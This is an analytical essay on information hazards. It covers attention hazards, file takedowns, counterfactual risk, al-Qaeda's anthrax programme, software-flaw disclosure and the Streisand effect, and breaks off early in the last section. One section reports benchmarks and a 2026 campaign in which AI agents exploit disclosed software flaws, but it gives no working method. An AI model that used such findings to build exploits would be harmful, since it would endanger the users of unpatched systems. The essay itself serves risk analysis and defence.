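# Attention hazards and the recall of information published online

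## How information spreads online and how it is withdrawn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. It sorts these risks into about thirty types, from weapon blueprints to spoiled film endings. The internet makes them harder to manage, because publishing a document worldwide costs almost nothing and withdrawing it may be impossible. Someone who finds a dangerous document online can warn people about it or try to get it removed, but people who work on security, biology and artificial intelligence disagree about whether either step helps. A warning may lead people who would misuse the material to it, an attempt at removal may draw attention to it, and a copy may appear elsewhere the next day.

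### What counts as an information hazard

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, although false information, such as a wrong dosage, also does harm. The definition concerns risk, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies catastrophic risks, makes this point in a guide to the term. It also corrects the common misreading that an information hazard is a truth that hurts whoever learns it. Some do, as when someone learns the ending of a film, but the cases that worry people most involve harm to people other than the one who has the information.

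Bostrom distinguishes data hazards from idea hazards. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without the details. His example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs to work out the rest. Sometimes a developer only needs to see that somebody else has done it.

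Detailed data are easier to withdraw than ideas. Readers are unlikely to memorise a genetic sequence thousands of letters long, so those who did not save the file lose the sequence once the file is gone. An idea can be short enough to remember, so people who have read it still know it after the page is deleted.

Bostrom offers a vocabulary for these harms but does not try to estimate how common or serious they are. He thinks the best response in many cases is to ignore the hazard, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms.

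### How one file becomes many

When someone puts a document on a website, the file sits on a computer that belongs to a host, a company that stores material for its customers and sends it to anyone who requests the right address. Reading the file creates another copy, because the host sends the document to the reader's computer, where the browser usually keeps it for a while.

A busy site often pays a delivery network to keep a cache, a store of temporary copies, on computers near its readers, so that each request does not have to travel to the original. Caches rarely interfere with a later withdrawal, because the copies expire and the network then fetches a fresh version from the host. A mirror, which is a copy that somebody deliberately keeps at another address, is harder to remove. People set up mirrors sometimes to share the load and often to defeat removal. They can choose a host in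 another country, and deleting the original does not affect the mirror.

Peer-to-peer sharing works without a central host. The file travels in small pieces, and everyone who downloads it also passes pieces on to others. A newcomer's software needs only a short fingerprint of the file, which it uses to find people who hold the pieces and to check that each piece is genuine. The file remains available as long as the people connected hold all the pieces between them. If too many of them disconnect, it becomes unavailable until the missing pieces are back online.

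People also download files to laptops, memory sticks and backup drives, where the copies have no web address. A host's records may show how many times people requested a file, but not who kept it. Strangers cannot use a private copy while it stays private, but its owner can quickly repost it, even years later.

### What a takedown notice does

In a takedown, a host or platform removes material after a notice, an order or an automatic match. The best-known procedure comes from American copyright law, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out the steps. The owner of a work sends the service a signed notice that identifies the work and the location of the infringing copy. The service promptly removes the copy or cuts off access to it, and tells the uploader. If the uploader sends a counter-notice claiming a mistake, the service restores the material after ten to fourteen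 business days, unless the owner goes to court first.

Services do not have to do any of this. Those that comply gain protection from money damages over what their users post, but a service that does not fear American damages can ignore the notice.

The notice procedure applies to services that host, cache or link to files, including search engines. When a search engine complies, it removes its link, but the file stays on its host. The procedure does not cover companies that only carry traffic, such as cable and mobile operators, although a court can order them to block a particular foreign site or close a customer's account. Rightsholders have also sued these carriers over their customers' infringement. Cox Communications, an American internet provider, received more than 163,000 notices in two years, according to Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026), and lost a billion-dollar verdict,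 which the Supreme Court reversed in March 2026. Under the resulting rule, as summarized in the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it, and mere knowledge of it is not enough. Companies that carry peer-to-peer traffic therefore have less legal reason to act on notices than before.

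A copyright takedown notice covers material at a particular location. The Copyright Office tells owners that they may still see their work after a takedown, either because the uploader sent a counter-notice or because they are looking at a different copy. The owner therefore has to send a separate notice to the host of each mirror, and has no host to notify about copies that people have downloaded privately. Only the copyright owner or an agent may send a notice, so a microbiologist who finds a stranger's instructions for making a toxin has to rely on the host's own rules or on other laws.

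### What publishing adds

Whether removal is worth the effort depends on counterfactual risk, the harm that publishing adds to what would have happened without it. Two posts that might look equally alarming can differ widely in this risk. Suppose a hundred people would misuse a certain fact if they had it (the figures here are invented). If the fact is in every library, perhaps 95 of them would find it anyway, so a blog post that reaches all hundred adds five people who would misuse it. If only ten scientists know the fact and none of the hundred does, a post that reaches sixty of the hundred adds sixty.

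The library figure depends on the unstated assumption that people with bad intentions go to libraries. If only 20 of the 100 would ever have looked the fact up, and 60 of them know it after the post, then 40 more people know it because of the post, even though the fact was already public.

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that the risk of publicising an easy discovery depends on who the adversaries are. A few sophisticated adversaries probably know it already or will soon discover it, so sharing it widely adds little risk and may help defenders. If the adversaries are numerous and unskilled, publicising it can be risky, because many of them would never have made the discovery themselves. Lewis and colleagues suggest that information should count as highly hazardous only if it gives a significant capacity for harm beyond what is already widely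 available. If a weapon requires several pieces of knowledge, publishing the one that is hardest to find is the most dangerous.

The comparison also shifts with time. Convergence Analysis uses "counterfactual rarity" for the number of people who already have a piece of information or will have it soon anyway. A discovery that three laboratories are about to make is less rare, in this sense, than its present secrecy suggests. A sound judgement that something can be published may also go out of date. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing on biological risk, hold that publishing the smallpox genome online was not particularly dangerous at the time, because nobody yet had the technology to build an organism from a sequence, but that the published genome grew more dangerous as DNA synthesis became cheap.

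People who work on AI call the same comparison marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines this as the added risk of releasing AI openly compared with existing alternatives such as closed models, and warns that each release raises the baseline for judging the next one. If ten releases each equip three more of the hundred people above, they equip thirty in all, though nobody approved more than three at a time.

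### Two claims and a dilemma

Most arguments about dangerous material online rest on two claims that people often treat as one. The backfire claim is that drawing attention to dangerous information, or trying to suppress it, can make it more dangerous. This includes attention hazard, the added risk from pointing out potent ideas or data even when people already know them, and the Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress information makes it spread more widely than it otherwise would have. The recall claim is that once information is online, nobody can recall it, meaning make it unavailable to those who want it.

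Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) states without qualification that high-risk biological data can't be recalled once it is on the open web. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a proposal for controls on the data that train biological AI models, applies its governance framework to newly created data, where controls could still help if that claim is right. Convergence Analysis is a little more careful, saying that information can drift into obscurity but that no one can really "un-share" it.

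Whether attention makes a file more dangerous and whether the file can be recalled are separate questions. For example, a newspaper might mention a long technical file stored on a single server. Thousands of people look at it that morning, a few of them with bad intentions, and the host deletes it by evening before anyone has saved a copy. The attention raised the danger for a day, but the deletion still worked. Conversely, if everyone who would ever want a file already had it on their hard drive, no order could recall it, but a newspaper article about it would do no damage.

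If only the backfire claim were true, someone who found dangerous information in public view could quietly ask the host to remove it and then discuss it freely. If only the recall claim were true, trying to remove it would be a waste of time and a warning would do no harm, so the finder should warn everyone and let them build defences. If both are true, a public warning leads people to something that nobody can then take away, while silence leaves it there for anyone who happens on it. It is easy to forget that silence also keeps the news from people who might prepare. Lewis and colleagues point out that secrecy weakens the people who would have to respond to a threat, and Crawford and colleagues complain that in their own community, calling something an "info hazard" shuts down discussion even of material that is already available.

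The severity of the dilemma depends on how strong the claims are. The claim that attention can raise danger holds whether the increase is large or tiny. A file may be beyond recall only in the sense that a determined expert could still find a copy after everyone else had given up.

On 16 March 2006 the office of the US Director of National Intelligence began to post captured Iraqi documents online, at the urging of several members of Congress. Paul Kerr, in *Problems With Iraq, Weapons Persist*, reports what followed. In April the head of the United Nations commission that had inspected Iraq's weapons told American officials that he was worried about one of the files, which contained recipes for chemical weapons. It came off the site about a week later. Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes, were also concerned about the site. An agency official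 said that they had raised their concerns only internally, and that the agency had not yet warned Washington when the *New York Times* took up the story in November. That story concerned nuclear weapons, and this time the government closed the whole site.

According to Voice of America, the site closed late on a Thursday, after the newspaper had asked officials about the experts' complaints, and the article appeared the next day. Readers who then went looking for the site would have found it closed, and would have needed a copy saved during the previous seven and a half months.

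Whether the publicity did any harm depends on counterfactual risk, and experts disagreed about that risk. Voice of America reported that arms-control officials thought the documents went beyond what was available elsewhere. In *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site*, the Federation of American Scientists was sceptical, saying that the basics of building a nuclear weapon had long been public and that talk of "cookbooks" grossly exaggerated the value of such papers. The Federation worried more about the reaction. An earlier *Times* story, in January 2002, had prompted officials to withdraw many thousands of declassified documents, which the Federation thought was probably prudent, and then to keep tightening their controls on unclassified information. It expected the Iraqi story to lead to even tighter controls.

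## Attention hazards: when pointing at known information raises risk

The Federation of American Scientists played down the Iraqi papers because the basics of bomb-building had long been public. That addresses concerns about revealing secrets, but an attention hazard can arise from information that is already public. Bostrom thinks discussing an idea in the public domain can still do further harm.

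Burglary shows how an attention hazard differs from the other hazards on Bostrom's list. The code to a house alarm is a data hazard, and the news that a common type of lock has a weakness is an idea hazard. If anyone walking down Mill Lane can see that its houses have no alarms, a local newspaper article deploring this is an attention hazard. Burglars could have learned the same thing by walking down the street, but the article gives those who had been picking streets at random a reason to pick Mill Lane.

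Bostrom also lists template hazards, in which people copy an example, such as a celebrated thief, and evocation hazards, in which the way something is told causes harm. A thrilling account of a robbery, for example, can stir impulses that a dry police report would not. Both change how people behave or feel, whereas an attention hazard may leave people's goals unchanged and only direct them to a better place to look.

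### What an attacker learns from concern

An attacker who wants to do great harm has to search through countless possible methods. Defenders have often done part of that search already, because they need to know where they are weakest. Bostrom argues that if they talk mostly about viruses, an adversary may infer that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals, without having learned any virology. The better defenders are at identifying their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker. A clumsy attempt to suppress the subject can give the same clue.

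Suppose an attacker has 50 avenues to choose from, only one of which is potent, and can try only 3. Choosing at random, the attacker has a 6% chance of finding the potent one. If a panel of experts then publishes a list of the 5 avenues that worry it most, and the potent one is among them, trying 3 from the list gives a 60% chance. The list makes the attacker ten times as likely to pick the right avenue, even though it doesn't explain how to do anything.

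If one of N avenues is potent, an attacker who can try k of them has a k/N chance of finding it. A list of m avenues that includes the potent one raises that chance to k/m, provided that m is at least k. The increase depends on how much the list shortens the search, and even an unreliable list can help. Suppose a list names a tenth of the avenues and the attacker can try 60% of those listed. If only half of such lists included the potent avenue, an attacker who followed one would still have a 30% chance of finding it, compared with 6% from guessing. Following a list beats guessing as long as more than one list in ten is right.

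The warning helps only attackers who were not already looking there. An attacker who had privately drawn up the same list of five has a 60% chance both before and after the panel meets. If nine in ten attackers were already working through the five, the warning raises the average chance from 54.6% to 60%.

An attacker who picks the right avenue is also far from certain to succeed. If only one attacker in a hundred could carry out the plan, the increase from 6% to 60% would become an increase from 0.06% to 0.6%. The risk would still grow tenfold, but it would be much smaller.

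### When a warning is worth giving

A warning is worth giving if it helps defenders more than attackers. The expected harm from a method of attack is roughly the number of attackers, times the chance that each chooses that method, times the chance that they can carry it out, times the damage if they do. A warning makes attackers more likely to choose the method and may increase their number. If defenders respond, their response lowers the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it would do.

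The table gives the break-even point in the example above, on the assumption that every attacker hears the warning and believes it.

| Attackers already looking among the five | Average chance of finding the potent avenue before the warning | Chance after the warning | Share of the harm that defenders must prevent to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 60% | 90% |
| Half | 33% | 60% | 45% |
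| Nine in ten | 54.6% | 60% | 9% |
| All | 60% | 60% | 0% |

Publishing a defence that stops four attacks in five would do more harm than staying silent if no attacker had thought of that method of attack, but even a mediocre defence would be worth publishing if nearly all of them had. The decision therefore depends most on what attackers are already doing, and the person making it usually knows little about that.

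A warning's benefit to defenders depends on whether it reaches people who can act, whether they would have acted anyway, how much their measures achieve and how long those measures take. Timing alone can decide whether a warning raises or lowers risk. An attacker may start the next day, while a vaccine or a new telephone system takes years, and until it arrives only attackers benefit. Telling defenders privately first can shorten that gap. Software companies routinely do this, because attackers start work on a flaw as soon as they hear of it. The scientists who warned in 2024 of mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, had no comparable small group who could fix the problem.

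Sometimes a defence will not be built without public concern. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, take the example of software that imitates a person's voice. Being careful about telling journalists how criminals could use it is one way to limit the attention hazard. But telephone companies may not spend money on making caller numbers harder to fake until the public is worried. Ovadya and Whittlestone do not say which consideration should take priority, and nobody could decide without some estimate of the quantities above.

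### Zawahiri's message

Attackers seldom explain where they got their ideas, which makes the theory hard to check, but one al-Qaeda leader did. After the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, bought two computers in Kabul that the seller said thieves had taken from the office of Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. In a 2009 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote at length from a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent to Atif on 15 April 1999.

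Zawahiri had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons, was passing on what he had learned, and wanted to find a specialist. He wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" that they were simple to make from easily available materials. He added that they were as destructive as nuclear weapons, that victims of a germ attack might go undetected for days, and that defence was very difficult.

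That is close to what Bostrom's argument predicts. The message also fits Ovadya and Whittlestone's distinction between two steps in the spread of a new method among wrongdoers. Someone has to notice the method, and then someone has to persuade whoever controls the money, which is easier with an authority to cite. Zawahiri was writing to a colleague with whom he was about to start a programme, and he cited the enemy's own fears.

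Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, connects the remark to William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on national television and said that the same amount of anthrax spread over Washington would kill half the city's population. Leitenberg thought this was greatly exaggerated. He estimated that about fifty kilograms, more than twenty times as much, could cause anywhere from no deaths to 95,000, depending on the city, the weather and the quality of the material. Pita and Gunaratna say only that Zawahiri was "possibly" thinking of Cohen, although they mention an allegation that a photograph of Cohen with the bag was found in Afghanistan.

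Atif and Zawahiri started their programme in May 1999, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000 and the code name "Yogurt". They recruited Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist, who travelled to Europe and wrote back that he had obtained neither a dangerous strain of anthrax nor the vaccine to protect those who would handle it. He also complained about money. Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, was a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree from a Californian university. He worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the 2001 invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon it, and the Malaysian police arrested him that December. Al-Qaeda never carried out an anthrax attack.

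### How much weight the message can bear

Al-Qaeda was interested in weapons of mass destruction before Cohen bought the sugar. Pita and Gunaratna report that it had a committee for them in the early 1990s, and that former CIA director George Tenet dated its interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, adds that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s. Zawahiri's claim that concern in America first alerted al-Qaeda to such weapons therefore looks doubtful if taken literally.

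The earlier evidence is mostly about nuclear and chemical weapons, though, and Zawahiri's organisation could have wanted a bomb for years before it thought seriously about germs. People often cite Bin Laden's declaration that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty as proof of independent interest, but it dates from 1998, after Cohen's broadcast. Given these dates, American alarm could at most have moved biological weapons up an existing list. That would still be an attention hazard, since Bostrom's definition does not require the adversary to have been ignorant.

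It is also unclear what kind of talk would have influenced al Qaeda's leaders. Mowatt-Larssen, who spent years leading the American government's inquiry into the group's weapons, argues in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010) that its leaders chose weapons for their power to destroy particular targets and cared little about how easy they were to make. They left crude poisons to local cells, and Zawahiri called off a gas attack on the New York subway for "something better". If that is right, repeated warnings that germs were easy to make should not have impressed Zawahiri much. But he also wrote that germs were as destructive as nuclear weapons, a point Cohen had made vividly with his bag of sugar.

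Leitenberg argues that American officials and experts systematically exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism, crediting terrorists with skills that only large state programmes had possessed. This suggests that pointing al-Qaeda towards anthrax did little harm, because the group could not use it. But he also says the exaggeration was almost certainly the greatest single factor in provoking terrorists' interest in biological weapons. The main evidence he gives is the message and its link to Cohen, which is thin support for a claim about terrorists in general.

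How much danger the episode created depends on how close the programme came to succeeding, which is disputed. Harmouch writes that Ahmed and Sufaat obtained anthrax strains and that only the invasion stopped them. An American presidential commission on intelligence reported in 2005 that the programme had been further along than analysts thought. It mentioned reports that al-Qaeda had isolated a germ, which the commission called only "Agent X", but left open whether those reports were reliable. Leitenberg took Agent X to be anthrax, and concluded from the declassified papers that the group never obtained a strain that causes the disease. Ahmed's letters support that conclusion for Ahmed's own work, but Sufaat's months in Kandahar are harder to judge.

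The message is good evidence that enemies listen to public alarm and use it to argue among themselves for a weapon. Even on Harmouch's account, it does not show that al-Qaeda would have left anthrax alone if Cohen had kept quiet. It also concerns only one organisation, whose programme failed or was cut short.

### Attackers who already know

Discussing a known danger usually tells a state with a weapons programme nothing new, but al-Qaeda's reading suggests that it can alert other attackers. This limits a common reply to Bostrom, that serious attackers already know what is dangerous. Leitenberg describes 11 books and 21 journal papers on germs and germ warfare that American forces found at a training camp near Kandahar in December 2001. Nearly all of them dated from the 1950s and 1960s. The material had been publicly available for decades before al-Qaeda looked for it, and by Zawahiri's account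 the group did so after hearing its enemy's worries.

A subject can also receive so much attention that one more warning makes no difference. After the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans that autumn, almost every militant would have heard of biological weapons. Al-Qaeda did not need a warning to notice the Covid-19 pandemic either. Harmouch finds that the group's publications dwelt on the damage an "invisible enemy" had done to major economies.

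All this attention produced few attempts of the feared kind. In West Point's CTC Sentinel (2026), Peter Bergen finds that terrorists since 2001 have made only crude chemical weapons, with little success, and have mostly used guns, bombs and vehicles. In 2016, a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub, about ten times as many as the 2001 anthrax letters, which the FBI attributed to a leading government researcher on biological weapons. Bergen expects artificial intelligence and synthetic biology to lower the technical barriers. If they do, warnings that were nearly harmless when hardly anyone could act on them will become riskier.

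When information is already widely known, repeating it adds less risk than adding new detail. In the example of the 50 avenues, publishing the same list of 5 a second time leaves the attacker's chance at 60%. A report that rules out two of the 5 leaves 3 avenues for 3 tries, which raises the chance to 100%. Similarly, everyone may have heard that biology is dangerous, but a careful ranking of the most dangerous biology could still tell them something new.

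The strongest objection is that attention also recruits defenders. Leitenberg reports that some of the people who exaggerated the bioterrorist threat admitted doing so, and argued that the government would not otherwise pay for preparations. By the end of 2005 the United States had appropriated almost $30 billion for preparations in four years, though the attacks of 2001 must have done more to increase spending than any speech.

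Defenders also have to work out which threats to prepare for, however, and a warning can misdirect them. The director of the World Trade Center recalled that in 2001 security people were telling him that the threat was "chem-bio", and that he had bought protective suits and training for his staff; the hijackers used aeroplanes. Mowatt-Larssen allows that al-Qaeda's own talk of terrible weapons may have been a ruse to distract its enemies, in which case drawing attention to those weapons would have helped the attackers by misdirecting defenders.

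Defenders therefore gain more from a warning that includes steps they can take. A telephone company can follow advice to make caller numbers harder to fake even if no one publishes a guide to the most profitable frauds. Cohen's viewers learned that a small bag could kill half a city, but most of them could do little about it.

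## What happens after a software flaw is announced

People who hear that their software has a flaw can usually fix it by installing a repaired version from its maker. Software is also one of the few fields where researchers can count attacks before and after an announcement. Security companies collect reports of malicious files from millions of computers, and a public catalogue, the CVE database, gives each known flaw a number and a date.

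A flaw here is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something forbidden, such as reading private files. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw. The maker repairs the flaw with a patch, a small change to the program, and usually publishes an advisory to describe the problem and urge people to update. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the public knows of it. A one-day is a flaw that is already public but still present on machines whose owners have not updated.

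An advisory or a patch greatly narrows an attacker's search. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,507 old flaws from 188 widely used programs. The typical program had about 387,000 lines of code, and the typical patch changed seven of them, which anyone can find by comparing the old version with the new one. The typical description of a flaw was only 24 words long, but it gave the flaw's rough location, type and cause. Open-source programs publish their code, so their faulty lines were already public before the flaws were announced.

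### Attacks before and after disclosure, 2008 to 2011

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) found a way to date attacks that nobody had noticed at the time. They worked at Symantec, an antivirus company with records from 11 million Windows computers. Symantec's software recognised files that exploited particular flaws. Bilge and Dumitras collected the fingerprints of those files and looked for them in a history of everything consenting customers had downloaded since February 2008. If a malicious file appeared there before its flaw became public, somebody had been using the flaw in secret.

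Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to secret attacks. These early attacks had gone on for 312 days on average, and in one case for 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks had reached fewer than 1,000 computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. Bilge and Dumitras think the most likely reason is that other criminals reused exploits that had already worked.

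The highest figure may overstate the effect of disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections after it, so part of the jump may come from this change in measurement. Some flaws may also have become public because attacks were already growing. Since attackers already knew about all 18 flaws, the increase does not show what happens when someone announces a flaw that no attacker has found. Of the flaws in the study that attackers first used against these computers after disclosure, 42% came under attack within 30 days.

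### Exploitation in 2025 and 2026

Attackers ignore nearly all announced software flaws. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google's threat analysts saw attackers use only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed between January and August 2026. Monthly disclosures more than doubled over that period, from 5,045 to 10,740. The number of exploited flaws also grew, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. The analysts think most of this growth came from flaws that were already public, and that AI tools may be helping attackers work from patches and advisories. One group attacked a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week.

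The security firm Mandiant measures the average time from a patch's release to the first observed attack. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) gives the averages as 63 days in 2018–19, 5 days in 2023, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025. A negative number means that attackers struck before the patch came out, so the patch cannot have prompted the attack. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* gives the last figure as "under seven days", which omits the minus sign. Attackers who study patches faster can bring the average down towards zero, but only zero-days can bring it below zero.

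*AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the delay between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation fell from nearly a year in 2021 to about a day in 2026, according to the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks it. The site covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used. Flaws from 2026 have also had only months to come under attack, so the recent average leaves out any that will be exploited later. Counts of exploited flaws are less affected by that problem. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, confirmed exploitation of 146 newly disclosed serious flaws in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

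One campaign shows how quickly attackers can now use an announcement. In August 2026 someone used a few hundred AI agents (programs in which a language model uses software tools by itself) to attack a print-management system common in schools. The agents exploited two flaws that had been public for four days, and broke into the first victim less than four hours after starting. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an article in an investment firm's newsletter, put the number of victims at 395 organisations, citing the security company GreyNoise.

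Owners update more slowly than that, although sources disagree about whether they are getting faster. The Costa Rica News cites an industry report in which the median time to finish installing a patch rose from 32 to 43 days. In Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026), the security-testing company Synack reports that the average time to fix a flaw fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025. Synack measured its own customers, who pay to have their flaws found and are probably more diligent than most. On either figure, an attacker who needs four days still has about a month before a typical owner fixes the flaw.

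### What a pointer is worth to an AI agent

Counts of real attacks cannot show what the attackers would have done without the announcement. Tests of AI agents come closer, because researchers can have the same agent try to exploit the same flaw with and without a description of it.

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, gave an agent running GPT-4 five attempts to exploit each of 15 known flaws in isolated copies of the software. The agent exploited 13 flaws when given their public descriptions, but only one without them. The descriptions helped the agent exploit the flaws as well as find them. Without the descriptions, it identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one of those five.

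Wang and colleagues used an easier standard, in which the agent only had to make the program crash in the way that the patch prevents. Their agent, running GPT-4.1, did this for 3.5% of the flaws when it had only the code, and for about 9.4% when it also had the short description. The test without a description did not count finding a different flaw, so the comparison exaggerates how much a description helps attackers who would accept any flaw that works, as attackers usually would.

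The description multiplied success by 13 in the 2024 test and by less than three in Wang and colleagues' test, but the tests used different models and standards of success, so the results do not show a trend. The search model in the previous section implies that a pointer should help agents less if they can find most flaws unaided.

Several benchmarks from 2026 still treat finding the flaw as a separate obstacle. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested attacks on web applications, most agents did substantially better when given the address of the vulnerable page. *AgentXploit* (2026) uses 72 real flaws from 12 software projects, and its main result is how often agents succeed when they must find the flaw themselves. Agents get the description and the goal of the attack only in a separate diagnostic test, which helps to tell failures to find a flaw from failures to exploit it. *Re-Evaluating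 EVMBench* (2026), a study of agents that attack financial programs on blockchains, quotes an earlier finding that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck".

Once one source has pointed to a flaw, a second adds much less. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), all the agents had the patch, and some also received a description of the flaw. OpenAI's Codex agent exploited 12 of 50 flaws without the description and 10 with it, while an agent running the Chinese model Kimi exploited only one, with the description. Codex identified 45 of the 50 flaws from the patch alone. In one case, though, the description cut the work from 10.7 hours to 2.6 and the cost from $56.30 to $9.39.

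Knowing about a flaw does not guarantee a successful attack. In *ExploitGym*, Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents an input that already triggered a flaw and asked them to turn it into a real attack. Even the best agents succeeded on only some of the 898 cases.

A rumour of a flaw may sometimes be enough for an attacker to exploit it. The programmer Willison (2026) reports what happened to Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who maintains open-source software. About ten minutes after Madhavapeddy's project shared a fix for discussion, his website began to receive probes for that kind of flaw. Automated scanners probe websites all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence. But he also found that his own AI agents could work out the exploit from a rough idea of the subject. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, the security expert Schneier (2026) took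 this as a warning about how little an attacker now needs.

### Telling the maker first

Coordinated disclosure is meant to give defenders a head start. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, who confirms it and writes a patch. If other companies distribute the same software, they may learn of the flaw under an embargo, a promise to keep quiet until an agreed date. On that date the maker releases the patch and the finder publishes an account of the flaw. If the maker has not produced a patch by the deadline, usually 90 days after the report, the finder publishes anyway.

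In 2026 researchers at the security company Wiz followed this procedure with flaws in PHP, a language that runs much of the web. The timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces starts with a discovery on 19 August and a report to PHP's security team on 24 August. The team acknowledged the report on 21 September and released patched versions on 21 October, 58 days after the report. Ezra and Zhang write that the flaws leaked before the patch, and attempts to exploit them reached Amazon's decoy servers on 17 October.

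Supporters of immediate publication argue that a software maker who can keep a flaw quiet has little reason to fix it quickly. According to Bilge and Dumitras, these supporters accept that publication brings more attacks and count on those attacks to force a repair. When Bilge and Dumitras wrote, researchers had not settled whether this approach improves security. One study they cite found that disclosure made software more secure, another did not find equally strong evidence in a smaller data set, and two theoretical analyses disagreed about whether patches would promptly follow.

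A deadline keeps pressure on the maker to repair the flaw and spares users a period when every attacker knows about it and no repair exists. But it assumes that few other people will find the flaw during the wait, which the security analyst Himanshu Anand disputes in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. When he reported a flaw in an online shop, he learned he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks, and he wondered how many others had found it and kept quiet. In another case, a researcher agreed a five-day embargo with the distributors of Linux, but it collapsed within hours because other people had independently found and published the same type of flaw.

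Anand wants shorter deadlines, but they help only if makers can meet them. PHP's team took four weeks to acknowledge the report, so a seven-day limit would have made the flaws public before any patch existed. A finder therefore needs some idea of how quickly others will find the flaw and how quickly the maker can fix it.

The case for indefinite silence is strongest when nobody else is likely to find the flaw and nobody can fix it. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), on research by the RAND Corporation, notes that the choice between disclosure and silence had been hard to judge because so little was known about how long flaws stay hidden and how many of them other people find. Some people also stay silent for money. Bilge and Dumitras cite prices of up to $250,000 for an undisclosed flaw, with some sellers receiving instalments for as long as no patch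 appears. Public silence leaves victims exposed when attackers already know of a flaw. Across the 18 flaws Bilge and Dumitras studied, the victims of each flaw had no specific defence for ten months on average.

### Dangers without a patch

Coordinated disclosure works because a software maker can send one repair to millions of machines at almost no cost. If someone finds a weakness in a common mechanical lock, the manufacturer can redesign it in a month, but the old locks stay in doors until somebody replaces them. For a disease with no vaccine, there may be nobody who could use 90 days' advance notice, and a deadline puts no useful pressure on anyone.

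The figures on attacks are also hard to apply to other dangers. Criminals can copy an exploit for free and use it from home against thousands of strangers, so attacks can multiply sharply after disclosure. A weapon that needs a laboratory and skilled staff will not spread that way, however widely people discuss it. On the other hand, software attackers had more than 10,000 new flaws to choose from in August 2026 alone and passed over almost all of them. A warning about a rare danger competes with far fewer others for an attacker's attention.

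## The Streisand effect: when suppression spreads its target

Unlike people who issue warnings, people who try to remove information usually hope to avoid attention. When their efforts spread the information instead, the result is called the Streisand effect.

The effect is named after the singer Barbra Streisand. In February 2003 she sued Kenneth Adelman, who had photographed the California coast to document erosion, and the company that sold his pictures online. She asked for $50 million because one of the thousands of pictures showed her house in Malibu. Jansen and Martin (2015), in *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire*, report that the picture had six downloads before the lawsuit, two of them by her own lawyers. Within a month of the publicity it had more than 420,000. A Los Angeles court dismissed the suit that December, and in 2005 Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog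 Techdirt, coined the term.

The effect is much older than the internet. *Inhibition of Publication and Its Results*, a short notice from October 1877, reports that sales of a book in England rose from 500 copies before an indictment to about 125,000 after it. The book was probably *Fruits of Philosophy*, a pamphlet on birth control whose publishers, Annie Besant and Charles Bradlaugh, stood trial in London that year.

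### What counts as the effect

Suppression can fail without a Streisand effect. If a host deletes a file but the same few readers keep using a mirror, the removal has failed without anyone new hearing of the file.

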